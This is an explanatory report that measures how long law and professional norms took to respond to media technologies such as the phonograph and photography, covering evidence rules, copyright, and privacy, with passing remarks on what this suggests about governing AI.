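# How long law and professional norms took to adapt to past media technologies, and what that says about AI

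## What counts as a lag, and how it is measured

Photography, sound recording, broadcasting, photocopying and the web all let people do things that lawmakers had not foreseen. Legislatures, courts and professional bodies then had to decide who could copy, sell or broadcast the results, or rely on them as evidence. Some decisions came within a few years of the medium reaching the public, and others took most of a century. Scholars call this interval a lag, and people who want to know how long institutions will take to adjust to artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to study past lags for guidance. The lengths they find depend heavily on the start and end dates they choose.

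The length of a lag depends on which dates are chosen, as the phonograph shows. Thomas Edison invented a machine that recorded sound on tinfoil in 1877. He brought out a consumer model in 1893, and by 1901 he could mould cylinders in volume. The Victor Talking Machine Company introduced its ten-inch discs that same year. The US Congress passed a statute in 1909 that gave songwriters a fee when somebody recorded their songs, and another in 1971 that gave copyright to the recordings themselves. In *How Long Does It Take For Copyright Law To Catch Up*, a 2026 study of six music technologies, Rosenblatt and Singer count from 1901 to 1971, a lag of 70 years. Other choices give lags from 8 years (1901 to 1909) to 94 years (1877 to 1971).

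| Counting from | To the 1909 statute | To the 1971 statute |
|---|---|---|
| 1877 (invention) | 32 years | 94 years |
| 1893 (consumer model) | 16 years | 78 years |
| 1901 (mass production) | 8 years | 70 years |

Part of this spread comes from the starting year. The rest comes from Congress answering two separate questions. In 1909 it decided whether a record company must pay the songwriter, and in 1971 whether anyone could own the recording itself. A writer who says the law took 70 years to catch up with the phonograph is counting to the decision on owning recordings, while one who says eight is counting to the decision on paying songwriters.

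### Where the clock starts and stops

The *mass-medium date* is the year in which a technology became available to the public at scale, often long after its invention. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged* gives a practical reason to start there: a technology's risks show only once it has gained a reasonable share of its market, and regulators who wrote rules for every new invention would waste much of their effort on ones that fail. Counting from the invention of the phonograph in 1877 would add to Congress's lag 24 years in which recorded music had no mass market.

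Choosing the start date still takes judgement, and the choice matters most when the lag is short. Dating the phonograph from 1893 instead of 1901 doubles the interval to the 1909 statute but adds only about a ninth to the interval to 1971.

This report measures two lags, both in years from the mass-medium date. The *first-response lag* runs to the first authoritative rule on the question, whether a statute, a leading judgment or a professional code. The *settlement lag* runs to the last change that significantly altered the rule. The date of the first response, once found, is fairly certain. The settlement date is more provisional, because nobody can recognise the last significant change until some time has passed without another. Rosenblatt and Singer use much the same end point and leave out later bills that failed, so a question can count as settled while the parties are still lobbying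 over it. Where there is no answer yet, only a minimum lag can be given, and statisticians call such a case censored.

The lag in professional norms should be measured separately from the lag in law. A *professional norm* is a rule of conduct that an occupation sets for its own members, such as a bar association's ethics opinion or a press photographers' code. It binds fewer people than a statute does, and an occupation can adopt one without a parliamentary majority or a lawsuit. The Federation of American Scientists says that "soft law", meaning guidance without the force of statute, is quick to make but does not hold up forever, while "hard law" lasts but is expensive and inflexible. Norms and law can also conflict. For example, a newspaper may have the legal right to print a picture that its photographers' code tells them not to take. A single measure of both lags would end at whichever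 rule came first, which would usually make institutions look faster than they were and hide the years when a profession had a rule and the courts had none, or the reverse.

### The copyright terms

Copyright gives its owner *exclusive rights*, meaning that only the owner may do certain things with a work or allow others to do them. In US law, the main rights are to copy the work, adapt it, distribute copies, and perform or display it in public. A recorded song can involve two copyrights, one in the composition and one in the recording, and different people often own them. A new rule about one does not necessarily affect the other, as the phonograph dates show.

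*Fair use* is the US doctrine that permits some copying without the copyright owner's consent. Courts decide it case by case, weighing the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the copier took and the effect on the market for the original. It has no fixed list of permitted acts, so the first users of a new copying machine cannot be sure their copying is legal until a court rules.

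A *compulsory licence* lets anyone use a work for a set fee, without the owner's permission. Congress adopted one for songs in 1909. A *performance right* is the right to be paid when a work or recording is played to the public. American songwriters have this right against radio stations, but Congress has granted it for recordings only against digital services. An AM or FM station that plays a record therefore owes money for the song but not for the recorded performance.

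A *safe harbour* is a statutory protection from liability for a service that meets listed conditions. The best-known American one protects websites that host users' uploads if, among other things, they take down infringing material when the copyright owner notifies them. It does not change the uploader's liability.

### From cultural lag to the pacing problem

The American sociologist William F. Ogburn proposed the hypothesis of "cultural lag" in 1922, and *Making Order* (Jasanoff 2007) traces the "law lag" of later legal writing back to him. Ogburn separated material culture (machines, factories, buildings) from the customs, laws and institutions through which people adjust to it. He thought that material culture usually changes first in modern societies, and that people live through what he called a period of maladjustment until the rest catches up.

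Ogburn also tried to measure the lag between industrial accidents and workmen's compensation laws in the United States. Factories and railways were injuring many workers, but under the common law an injured worker had to sue and prove negligence. Employers had strong defences, including the rule that they were not liable for a fellow worker's carelessness. Workmen's compensation replaced the lawsuit with a nearly automatic payment based on the injury. Ogburn could date the end of the lag fairly easily, since no state had a compensation law in force before 1910 and 22 had one by 1915. The start was harder to date because nobody had counted early accidents. He took the roughly 3.5 million men in industrial occupations in 1870, applied a later death rate of about one per thousand, and got 3,500 deaths a year, which he thought was enough to justify compensation laws by then. He put the start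 at 1850–70 and the end at about 1915, a lag of roughly half a century.

The weak point of Ogburn's measure is its start date, which is when he judged that the country needed a new law. A reader who thinks the need arose in 1890 will get a lag half as long from the same facts. The date a technology became a mass medium is also imprecise, but choosing it does not require deciding what the law ought to have been. Ogburn's own evidence shows that machinery alone did not determine the length of the lag, since Germany and Austria enacted compensation laws in the 1880s, about three decades before most American states. He did not believe that material things always change first. The encyclopedia entry *Cultural Lag* gives his example of India in the early years of Buddhism, where religion drove change in the rest of the culture.

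The idea is now usually called the *pacing problem*. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, defined it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* as "where the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". International bodies have adopted the phrase for AI. For example, the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, uses it in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*.

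Ogburn described a delay between two dates. Marchant makes the stronger claim that the delay should be growing, because technologies are developing ever faster while legislatures gridlock, agencies' procedures become more rigid and courts remain slow. Dated cases can test this prediction.

Marchant told ASU News that regulators should not fix statutes for 20 years around a technology they do not yet understand. He prefers soft law, such as guidelines. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, he concedes that guidelines work better when companies have their own reasons to follow them, such as reputation or compatible products, and that companies are less likely to comply when guidelines hurt profits. If professions behave in the same way, they will probably adopt rules that protect their standing faster than rules that take work away from their members.

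### Objections to the metaphor of a race

In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) objects to the common metaphor of law and technology as runners, with law always behind. She argues that such metaphors "reify both technology and law", treating each as a thing at some measurable stage of progress, and she finds nothing in the literature to justify them. Her objection seems right as far as it goes, since there is no common scale for measuring the distance between American law in 1901 and the phonograph.

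She also points out that many inventions, such as the electric can opener, need no legal response. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, mocked a Vermont justice of the peace who felt unable to decide a case about a butter churn because he could find no law of churns. In a recent parallel cited by the Cato Institute, courts have used existing standards of professional conduct to discipline lawyers who filed documents with citations invented by AI.

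Rosenblatt and Singer leave the compact disc out of their six cases because it raised no significant new copyright issue. That is reasonable for their purpose, but a list of lags compiled this way contains only the technologies that caused trouble, so it cannot show how often the old rules were good enough.

Bennett Moses keeps part of the metaphor. She identifies four kinds of legal problem that can follow when a technology allows new forms of conduct. People may want a special law to ban, restrict or encourage the new conduct. It may be unclear how an existing rule applies to it. The rule may cover too much or too little, or the reason for it may have disappeared. In one of her examples, the drafters of the federal rules of civil procedure in the 1930s listed the things that one party to a lawsuit could demand from another, including papers, letters and photographs. After businesses began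 using computers, the rule-makers added computer data to the list in 1970.

Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies, objects instead that describing law as lagging treats technology as active and law as reactive, which hides the law that already existed. In her account, law supplies "an envelope of social order" within which people decide what a new object is and what they may do with it. As she notes in *Law, Science, and Technology*, patent and liability rules shape the conditions under which inventors and firms work. She calls the way law and technology shape each other "co-production". The abstract of the University of Oxford's *Clarendon Law Lectures 2025-26* takes the same view and states that the usual picture "profoundly misrepresents" how law, science and technology relate.

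Jasanoff's best example is *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*, the 1980 case in which the US Supreme Court allowed a patent on a living micro-organism. The Chief Justice wrote that judges and legislators could no more deter scientific inquiry than King Canute could command the tides. Yet the Court was in effect creating a new kind of property, which Jasanoff says had huge consequences for investment and research. She suggests that lawyers keep saying law lags behind technology partly because judges have to justify their decisions by enacted rules and precedent, and so have an interest in making new law look old.

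The phonograph fits her argument too. Record companies started out under a legal rule that favored them. American courts had held that a piano roll or a cylinder was not a copy of the song, so until 1909 the companies could record songs without paying for them.

Both objections are strong against any figure for how far "the law" trails "technology", but much weaker against the time a specific legal question took to get an answer. Examples are whether a record company must pay the songwriter and whether a court may admit a photograph as evidence. Some body has the authority to answer each question, and the answer has a date, so nobody needs to measure a stage of progress. The rule that applied at the outset becomes the baseline for later changes. This method also keeps the 1909 and 1971 statutes separate, and it makes the cases at least roughly comparable for anyone who wants a base rate,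 meaning a typical past figure to start a forecast from.

A long lag by this measure is not necessarily a failure. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that legislators should not chase technology, however fast it moves, and a reader who agrees may see some of the longest lags as restraint. A lag may also include years before anyone thought to raise the issue. In *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha observe that the European "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask search engines to remove links about them, emerged only after 20 years of growing internet traffic. Users in the 1990s could hardly have foreseen how a permanent record of trivial things would affect them, but a lag measured from the mass-medium date includes those years.

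The date of a rule is also weak evidence of whether people could use it. Lawfare notes that outdated procedures have often made legal protections against the dangers of technology ineffective in practice. In Ogburn's example of injured workers, New York had an employers' liability law in the first decade of the twentieth century, but insurance companies there reported paying in one case in eight.

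## Photographs as evidence in court

Courts in the United States, Britain and Canada normally admit a photograph if a witness who knows the scene swears that the photograph shows it accurately. This is a form of *authentication*, in which the person presenting an item of evidence must show that it is what they say it is. Judges took decades to reach this rule. In the meantime, some lawyers argued that a photograph was mere hearsay, and others that it was better evidence than any witness could give.

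The question of whether photographs can serve as evidence in court is about as old as photography. The French government made Louis Daguerre's process public in 1839, and the English inventor William Henry Fox Talbot described his own method the same year. In *The Pencil of Nature* (1844–46), Talbot printed a picture of ornate china and wrote that if a thief stole the china, the picture would be "evidence of a novel kind" in court. He left lawyers to guess how a judge and jury would respond to it.

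Few lawyers tried to find out for the next 15 years. As Carter explains in *Ocular Proof* (2010), a history of photographic evidence in the three countries, early cameras needed long exposures and strong light, so they could record little that mattered in a trial. Lower courts may have seen a few photographs, but nobody challenged them, and unchallenged evidence rarely appears in law reports. Cheap card portraits reached a mass market only around 1860, which is probably a better date than 1839 for when photography became a mass medium. Counting from then makes the courts look much quicker to adapt.

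### The first cases

The usual starting point in American law is the Supreme Court's *Luco et al. v. United States*, from the December term of 1859. The claimants relied on a California land grant that the government said was forged. The justices compared photographs of seals and signatures, and Justice Grier wrote that the court could see the forgery for itself. Later lawyers cited the case as a precedent for photographic evidence, but it is a weak one because neither side had objected to the photographs.

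At about the same time, Massachusetts's highest court ruled in *Marcy v. Barnes* (1860) that a jury could examine enlarged photographs of signatures alongside the originals. The judges compared this to using a magnifying glass and left the jury to decide whether the enlargements were accurate.

The first recorded use of photographs in an English court was in 1861, when the Crown prosecuted a telegraph company for obstructing a highway with its poles. Both sides submitted photographs of the road without objection. Justice Willes was the first English judge to explain why a photograph was admissible, in *R. v. Tolson* (1864). Mary Tolson was accused of bigamy, and the prosecution showed a photograph of her first husband to a woman who had been at the wedding. Willes told the jury that the picture was "only another species of the evidence which persons give of identity" when they speak from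 memory. The jury acquitted Tolson, but Willes's reasoning mattered later because it tied the photograph to what a witness remembered seeing.

### Hearsay, science or a copy

In Massachusetts, Hetty Robinson claimed the whole estate of her aunt, Sylvia Ann Howland, who had died in 1865 and left about two million dollars. Robinson relied on an earlier will, but the executor replied that somebody had traced the signature on a page attached to it. Photographers testified for both sides, with many exhibits, and contradicted one another. Robinson's lawyers called the photographs "hearsay of the sun", the best-known phrase in this history, and argued that all testimony based on them was inadmissible because nobody could establish the conditions in which they had been made.

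Hearsay is a statement made outside court that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. Courts generally exclude it because nobody can cross-examine the person who made it. The hearsay objection to photographs was serious because the sunlight that formed the image could not be cross-examined about the lens or the plate. No judge adopted the objection in the Howland case. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Associate Justice Nathan Clifford, Robinson v. Mandell (1868)*, Clifford dismissed the suit because state law barred Robinson from testifying about a contract with a dead woman, and without her testimony she could not prove her claim. He acknowledged that some of the evidence questions were new and important but declined to decide them.

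*The Legal Relations of Photographs* (1869), published in the American Law Register under the initials J.A.J., rejected the argument that photographs are hearsay. Hearsay is unreliable, J.A.J. wrote, because the witness may repeat the words wrongly, whereas a photograph shows the court exactly what the apparatus recorded. He thought photographs should rank as original evidence, above the memory of witnesses. He also wanted photographs taken of witnesses on the stand and of suspects under interrogation, to preserve "the lineaments of guilt or innocence". An English law journal that reprinted part of the article thought it necessary to tell readers that he was serious.

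Some judges came close to J.A.J.'s view in the 1870s. The defendant in *Udderzook v. Commonwealth* (1874) was a Pennsylvania man who had joined his brother-in-law, Goss, in a plan to fake Goss's death for the insurance money, and then murdered him. To prove that Goss was the man known locally as Wilson, the prosecution showed a photograph of Goss to a witness who had met only "Wilson". No expert testified that photographs were reliable. The court said that everything therefore depended on *judicial notice*, a court's acceptance of a fact as too well known to need proof, in a passage that the Tredyffrin Easttown Historical Society reprints. Chief Justice Agnew accepted photography as a proper means of producing likenesses and compared the image on the plate to the image on the retina. The Alabama Supreme Court followed him a year later in a case about the identity of a lynched man.

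Agnew had accepted that cameras in general produce good likenesses, but he had not said how a court should check a particular photograph. Other judges were already asking about that. In the *Taylor Will Case*, the New York Surrogate's Court refused to admit enlarged photographs of signatures. Carter recounts that the judge said he would need to know about the lens, the angle, the plate, the focus and the photographer's skill before he could rely on the enlargements.

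In 1877 the Texas Supreme Court considered whether photographs of documents could be used in place of the originals. William Eborn had sued his dead brother's estate on two notes from 1846, which the other side called forgeries. The defence sent photographs of the notes to witnesses in North Carolina, who said the handwriting was William's own. In *Eborn v. Zimpelman*, Justice Gould held that a photograph was a copy, like a letter-press copy, and that its accuracy was a question of fact. He rejected the argument that courts must treat photographs as mathematically exact. A party could use a photograph only when the original could not be obtained, and these originals were on file in the trial court.

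The Texas ruling seems narrower than Carter's account, which presents the court as especially sceptical of photography. Gould applied the old preference for original documents over copies, and he accepted that a likeness could identify a person where no better evidence was available. In *Leathers v. Salvor Wrecking* (1875), a federal court in Mississippi had used the same principle to admit photographic copies of government papers, because public policy required the originals to stay in Washington.

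### A witness for every photograph

Courts eventually adopted a simpler rule than either argument proposed. In *Blair v. Pelham* (1875), a claim over a defective road, the Massachusetts court held that a picture was admissible if somebody verified it as a true representation, "whether made by the hands of man or by photograph". The trial judge would decide whether the verification was good enough.

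New York's highest court gave the fullest reasons in 1881. The Rev. Edward Cowley, who ran a children's charity called the Shepherd's Fold, had been convicted of starving a boy named Louis Victor. The prosecution used a photograph of the boy taken before he entered the home and others taken about two weeks after he was admitted to hospital. The photographer swore that the later pictures were exact. A hospital doctor agreed, but said the boy's position hid some of his emaciation. Cowley objected without giving grounds, so the judges had to consider whether a photograph could ever be evidence.

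In *Cowley v. People* (spelled "Crowley" by some later writers), Chief Justice Folger of the New York Court of Appeals held that a photograph could be admitted as evidence if a witness swore it was accurate. A painted portrait was admissible if someone proved it accurate, and he saw no difference in kind between a painting and a photograph. He reasoned that words and photographs were both signs a witness could use to describe the boy in the case. Jurors could therefore see photographs "not as conclusive, but as aids", and the other side could dispute them. Requiring a witness also answered the objection that photographs were hearsay, because the witness could be cross-examined.

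A year later the Supreme Court of Georgia was less careful. It admitted a photograph of a murdered man's cut throat, and its chief justice said he could imagine no "more impartial and truthful witness than the sun". *The Similitude of the Wound* (Siegel, 2011) describes how, by the 1880s, some judges trusted the camera to record nature while others stressed its distortions and the ease of tampering.

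Concern about tampering strengthened support for the stricter view. Photographers had retouched and combined negatives from the start, and American courts heard testimony about doctored or misleading pictures in the 1870s, but early legal writers mostly ignored the problem. In 1886 the Albany Law Journal reprinted "The Photograph as a False Witness", an article on how framing, lenses and colour-sensitive plates could mislead a viewer. Carter concludes that growing awareness of manipulation made courts more sceptical, and that they required corroborating testimony to avoid being deceived. This scepticism seems to have reinforced an existing rule, since *Blair* and *Cowley* both came before the article and neither involved a suspected fake.

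By the turn of the century, courts generally required proof that a photograph was accurate. Kenner (1905), in *Photographs as Evidence*, called this rule "firmly settled" and knew of no case that held such proof unnecessary. John Henry Wigmore had stated the rule most strongly in 1904, in what became the leading American treatise on evidence. He wrote that a map, picture or diagram "is somebody's testimony, – or it is nothing". In his view, a photograph lets a witness convey what he saw more exactly than words allow. The witness need not have taken the photograph, as long as he can testify to what it shows. Mnookin's *Photographic Evidence*, a short guide to American practice, describes much the same requirement today.

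Britain and Canada adopted the rule later. The English authority is *Hindson v. Ashby* (1896), which excluded photographs that nobody had verified on oath. The Canadian authority is *R. v. Bannister* (1936), a New Brunswick murder appeal over autopsy photographs. The judges held that it did not matter who had developed the pictures or where they were taken, because two doctors could swear that they were accurate. In 1967 a Nova Scotia court restated the test, requiring photographs to be accurate, fair, free of any intention to mislead, and verified on oath by a capable person.

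| Country | Case | Years from 1839 | Years from about 1860 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | *Cowley v. People*, 1881 | 42 | 21 |
| Britain | *Hindson v. Ashby*, 1896 | 57 | 36 |
| Canada | *R. v. Bannister*, 1936 | 97 | 76 |

The Canadian figure probably overstates the delay. Wigmore's treatise covered Canadian decisions as well as American ones, so Canadian lawyers could look up the rule as early as 1904. An appeal court can announce a rule only when somebody appeals on the point, and apparently nobody did so in Canada until the 1930s. The first rulings came quickly. Counting from 1860, the lag was roughly zero in the United States and four years in Britain.

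### The analogy with maps

"The Image of Truth" (1998), by the legal scholar Jennifer Mnookin, gives the standard explanation of how judges handled photographs. Courts already let witnesses use maps and diagrams to explain their testimony, and judges treated photographs as another of these familiar aids. They therefore did not have to decide whether a camera had some special power to prove facts, and they kept oral testimony at the centre of the trial.

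Cheng (2026), in *Deepfakes, Photographs, and Trust in Evidence*, draws other motives from Mnookin's history. Some judges feared that an unquestionably accurate picture would replace the jury's judgment. Many also disliked evidence that needed no witness to prove it. On this reading, the analogy appealed to them because it made photographs less powerful as well as more familiar.

The judgments fit the thesis well. Folger compared the photograph to a portrait and to a written deposition, and the Massachusetts court ruled on plans and photographs in the same sentence. But photographs also changed the law of evidence. Mnookin herself argues that they did much to create the modern category of "demonstrative evidence", meaning exhibits that illustrate testimony, and lawyers still disagree about what belongs in it. *Bringing Demonstrative Evidence in from the Cold* (Howard and Barnum, 2016) describes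 a case that a federal appeals court sent back for a new trial because an exhibit of this kind had been misused. The defendant had won the first trial, but the plaintiff won $11 million in the second. Federal courts had no rule specifically on illustrative aids until December 2024.

The analogy also described practice poorly. Siegel notes that lawyers and juries often treated photographs as independent proof, whatever their official category. By 1905 the highest court in Illinois had allowed jurors to take photographs into deliberations, which fits poorly with the idea that a photograph merely illustrates what a witness said. Cheng thinks the theory got things "exactly backwards". In his view, people believe the witness because the picture supports the witness, and a clear photograph of a crash will usually persuade a jury more than the bystander who vouches for it.

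### Photographs nobody can vouch for

The analogy also has a more practical weakness, because it requires somebody to have seen what the photograph shows. With early X-rays, no doctor had seen the patient's bones or heart directly and could swear that the picture was accurate. Courts admitted X-ray pictures anyway if an expert testified that he had made them properly. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, and by 1905 Kenner could cite decisions from nine American states. Judges moved much faster than they had with photographs, presumably because they could extend the rule they already had.

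Surveillance cameras made the problem common. When a camera films a burglary in an empty shop, the burglar may be the only witness. Under Wigmore's rule, even a clear film would not count as evidence.

American courts responded with the *silent witness* rule, which lets a photograph or film prove what it shows without an eyewitness if other evidence shows that the process that made it was reliable. In an early example, *People v. Doggett* (1948), a California appeal court accepted a photograph of a sexual offence that no witness had described, after an expert testified that the print was not a fake. The California Supreme Court endorsed the principle in *People v. Bowley* (1963). The Federal Rules of Evidence, in force since 1975, also allow a party to authenticate evidence by describing a process and showing that it gives accurate results.

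*United States v. Taylor* (1976) shows how the rule works. Robbers had locked a bank's staff in the vault before the security camera started, so none of the tellers could say whether the film was accurate. Other witnesses explained how the film was loaded, how the camera was triggered, who handled the film afterwards and how it was developed. The federal appeals court held that this was enough to admit the film. State courts adopted the rule one by one, and Cheng cites a South Dakota decision from 2021 that was still setting out the rule's requirements.

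After these cases, the length of the settlement lag depends on whether the silent witness rule belongs to the same question as *Cowley*. If it does, American law took until at least 1976 to settle that question, 137 years after Daguerre and about 116 after cheap portraits. If surveillance cameras raised a separate question, the lag for ordinary photographs ends in the 1880s. The 1880s date is more useful for most comparisons, because the old rule still governs a photograph that a witness can vouch for. The 1976 date shows that a rule can seem settled for 60 years only because nobody has yet used the technology in a way the rule can't handle.

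In the 1990s some American scholars wanted courts to exclude every digital photograph without incontrovertible proof of its accuracy, and others called for legislation because they thought judges moved too slowly. Neither happened. In 1998 a House of Lords committee advised against special requirements for digital images, preferring better-informed judges and secure records of how the police had handled each image. In 2007 a federal judge in Maryland reviewed the American rules at length and applied them to digital pictures without adding to them. The committee that drafts the federal rules rejected a general rule on authenticating digital evidence in 2014, though it has since worked on one for deepfakes. In *Deepest Fakes*, Cheng, Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026) expect courts to handle deepfakes largely with the methods they already have.

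## Photographs: copyright, privacy and the ethics of news pictures

Photography raised three more questions outside the courtroom: whether photographers could stop other people copying their pictures, whether people who found their faces on advertisements could have the pictures withdrawn, and how far newspapers could alter a picture and still present it as news. Britain settled the main copyright question in 1862, about two years after cheap card portraits reached a mass market, but American press photographers had no national association to write a code until 1946.

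### Copyright for photographers

Copyright mattered little to the first photographers because nobody could print copies of their work. A daguerreotype was a single positive image (Brauneis, 2020, *Understanding Copyright's First Encounter with the Fine Arts*). In the 1850s, it gave way to processes that used a negative, from which a studio could print any number of copies, and piracy became worthwhile. Some American photographers claimed copyright before they had it. An 1862 card by the Civil War photographer Mathew Brady, reproduced in *Entered According to Act of Congress* (Guthrie, 2019), carries a printed copyright notice, but Congress did not extend copyright to photographs until 1865.

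In Britain, photographers gained copyright largely because painters were campaigning for their own. Engravers had had copyright since 1735, but painters had none in their paintings. Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on Fine Arts Copyright Act 1862*, traces the campaign to a committee that the Society of Arts appointed in December 1857. The committee wanted to protect photographs too, although it classed them with engravings and casts as works "of a more imitative character". Parliament did little until shortly before London's International Exhibition of 1862, whose organisers were inviting foreign artists to send works that British law did not protect.

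One member of the House of Commons objected that photography was "not a fine art, but a mechanical process". The Solicitor General, Roundell Palmer, partly agreed but argued that photographers had spent heavily on journeys to the Crimea, Syria and Egypt, and that rivals should not be free to copy their pictures as soon as the photographers came home. In the Lords, Earl Stanhope said that two people could photograph the Colosseum from the same spot, and he could not see how a court would tell a copy from an original. The Lord Chancellor replied that two photographers would hardly ever have exactly the same light and position.

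The UK Parliament's *Fine Arts Copyright Act 1862* became law on 29 July. It protected original paintings, drawings and photographs for the author's life plus seven years, though authors had to register a work before they could sue. Photographs therefore gained copyright on the same day as paintings, which British artists had sold without it for well over a century. Some lawyers remained unconvinced, and fifty years later Christian's *Law For Photographers* still quoted a judge's remark that the Act treated photography "as if it were an art".

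Mostly IP History's *The Forgotten Origins of Copyright for Photographs* (2017) shows that Congress had been considering copyright for photographs for at least a year before it passed the American statute of 1865. The evidence is a handwritten bill, found in the National Archives, that Thomas Jenckes had introduced in the House in 1864. Jenckes proposed a separate register for photographs, with a term of 28 years and a possible 14 more. He also wanted the law to treat anyone who retouched a protected photograph to get round the copyright as a copyist. The bill that became law moved quickly once a Senate committee reported it on 22 February 1865. The House passed it on 2 March and President Lincoln signed it the next day.

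Congress passed a much simpler clause that extended the existing rules for prints and engravings to photographs and their negatives. It made a similar choice in 1870, when it added paintings and sculpture to the copyright statute after a group of New York artists failed to win support for a separate scheme. Brauneis concludes that legislators find it easier to expand an existing system than to negotiate every term of a new one. That probably helps explain why photographers waited only about five years from 1860 for copyright protection.

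### The machine and the author

The 1865 statute was open to a constitutional objection. The US Constitution allows Congress to give "authors" exclusive rights in their "writings". If a camera made the picture, a photograph had no author and Congress could not protect it. The objection reached the Supreme Court in a case about a portrait of Oscar Wilde, taken in January 1882 at the New York studio of Napoleon Sarony, a celebrity photographer. The Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company had copied the portrait without permission, and a trial court ordered it to pay $610 over about 85,000 copies.

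The company argued that a photograph merely reproduced the features of whatever stood before the lens. Inventors could patent the chemicals and machinery, but the person who used them did only manual work, and a photograph's highest merit was its accuracy. It said paintings and engravings were different because they expressed an idea in somebody's mind.

In *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument in two steps. Justice Miller began with the Constitution's word "writings". Congress had protected maps and charts in 1790 and added prints in 1802. Many of those legislators had helped draft the Constitution, so they presumably knew what the word meant. Miller concluded that it covered every form in which an author gives visible expression to the ideas in his mind. The 1802 list probably left out photographs only because they did not yet exist.

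Miller then asked whether this photograph expressed Sarony's ideas. The trial court had found that Sarony posed Wilde, chose and arranged the costume and draperies, arranged the light and shade, and drew out the expression he wanted. The justices held that these choices made him the author of an original work of art. Miller wrote that they would "decide nothing" on whether the company was right about the "ordinary production of a photograph".

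The Court's account of Sarony's work was incomplete. Farley, in *The Lingering Effects of Copyright's Response to the Invention of Photography*, points out that Sarony employed a cameraman, Benjamin Richardson, to operate the camera and seems to have left the technical decisions to him. Wilde, who had made himself a public character, presumably had some say in the pose. The Court also left out retouching, at which Sarony was skilled and which looks much more like a painter's work. Farley argues that because the justices based authorship only on what happened before the exposure, judges could keep treating the exposure itself as automatic, and therefore as reliable evidence.

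That explanation may be too simple. The list of choices came directly from the trial court's findings, which followed Sarony's own claims. American courts were also starting to require a witness to vouch for each photograph, so the law of evidence did not depend on the camera being automatic.

Over the next few decades, lower courts ruled on the ordinary photographs that Miller had set aside. Benjamin Falk, another New York portraitist, brought many of the cases, and his name appears in at least ten reported lawsuits. In one, the judge upheld the copyright even though the baby in the picture had put her finger in her mouth without any direction from Falk. In 1897 a Louisiana court ruled against Falk because he had said that he was the author without showing any intellectual effort. Later judges looked for any choice the photographer had made. One held in 1916 that deciding when to photograph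 the New York Public Library took originality, and in 1918 another protected a high-school class picture because the photographer had arranged some 500 students on the steps.

Newspapers had begun to print photographs by then, and were being sued over them. According to *Photography VS the Press*, publishers responded to photographers' early victories in court by lobbying for an amendment to the Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1895. The amendment limited the penalties for copying most photographs.

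*Jewelers' Circular Pub. Co. v. Keystone Pub. Co* (1921), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, largely ended the dispute over ordinary photographs. Judge Learned Hand read the Copyright Act of 1909 as covering every photograph, because "no photograph, however simple" could escape its author's personal influence. Counting from 1860, American photographers waited 5 years for a statute covering photographs, 24 for a ruling that it was constitutional, and 61 for a court to say plainly that an everyday snapshot had an author. Farley notes that the doctrine still fits pictures from satellites and surveillance cameras badly. Generative AI has reopened the argument over whether work made with a machine has an author.

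### The right to privacy

Copyright gave the person in the picture no rights. In 1894 the actress Marie Jansen wanted to let the New York World illustrate an article about her with a portrait by the photographer Falk, but a court held that the copyright was Falk's alone. A sitter who wanted to keep a picture out of circulation could sometimes rely on her contract with the photographer. In 1888 an English court ruled on this ground for a woman whose photographer had turned her portrait into a Christmas card. When the court asked about a picture taken "on the sly", her lawyer conceded that there would be no contract to enforce.

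George Eastman introduced the Kodak camera in the same year. It cost $25 and held film for a hundred pictures. When the film was finished, the owner posted the whole camera back to the company, which developed the pictures and reloaded the camera for $10. Amateurs could now photograph strangers who had not agreed to pose and might not notice.

In December 1890 the Boston lawyers Brandeis and Warren complained in *The Right to Privacy*, a Harvard Law Review article, that "instantaneous photographs and newspaper enterprise" had invaded private life. They argued that contract law could not help someone who had been photographed secretly. Courts had long stopped people from publishing others' private letters and drawings, usually on the grounds that this protected property. Brandeis and Warren said the real principle was an "inviolate personality", which should also protect a person's face.

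Jones (2017), in *Does Technology Drive Law*, doubts the story lawyers often tell, that a new camera led directly to a new right. She notes that the Kodak's price of $25 was a lot of money and that Eastman did not sell a camera for everyone until 1900, when he brought out the one-dollar Brownie and advertised it to children. If photography became a mass hobby only with the Brownie, Brandeis and Warren's article appeared ten years before that happened. They were also reacting to newspaper gossip and to a middle class that had become more anxious about its public image. The Kodak still seems a reasonable starting point, since amateurs took it up eagerly despite the price, but it explains only part of Brandeis and Warren's complaint.

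The leading case concerned an advertisement rather than a hidden camera. The Franklin Mills Company had used a portrait of a young woman, Abigail Roberson, to sell its flour without asking her. About 25,000 lithographs of her face appeared in shops, warehouses and saloons under the words "Flour of the Family". Roberson said that people had jeered at her and that the shock had confined her to bed. She asked for $15,000 and an order to stop the advertisements. Two lower courts sided with her.

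The New York Court of Appeals ruled against Roberson by four votes to three in *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Co* (1902). Chief Judge Parker wrote that no court had ever established a right of privacy and that the great legal commentators had never mentioned one. He found that each of the English cases Brandeis and Warren relied on rested on property, contract or a breach of trust. He also worried that if Roberson could stop people from publishing her picture, others could sue over a written description, a remark about their looks or a spoken insult, and the courts would face a "vast amount of litigation".

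Roberson could not easily sue for libel either. The New York Court of Appeals accepted that a picture could be libellous if it exposed someone to ridicule, for instance by linking a woman to certain medicines. But the picture of Roberson on the flour advertisement was a good likeness, and she had not alleged that the picture itself exposed her to ridicule.

Judge Gray, dissenting, was as resigned to the camera as the majority, and called secret photography an "irremediable and irrepressible feature of the social evolution". But he objected to people making money from the photographs, and thought that if Roberson's face had commercial value, it belonged to her.

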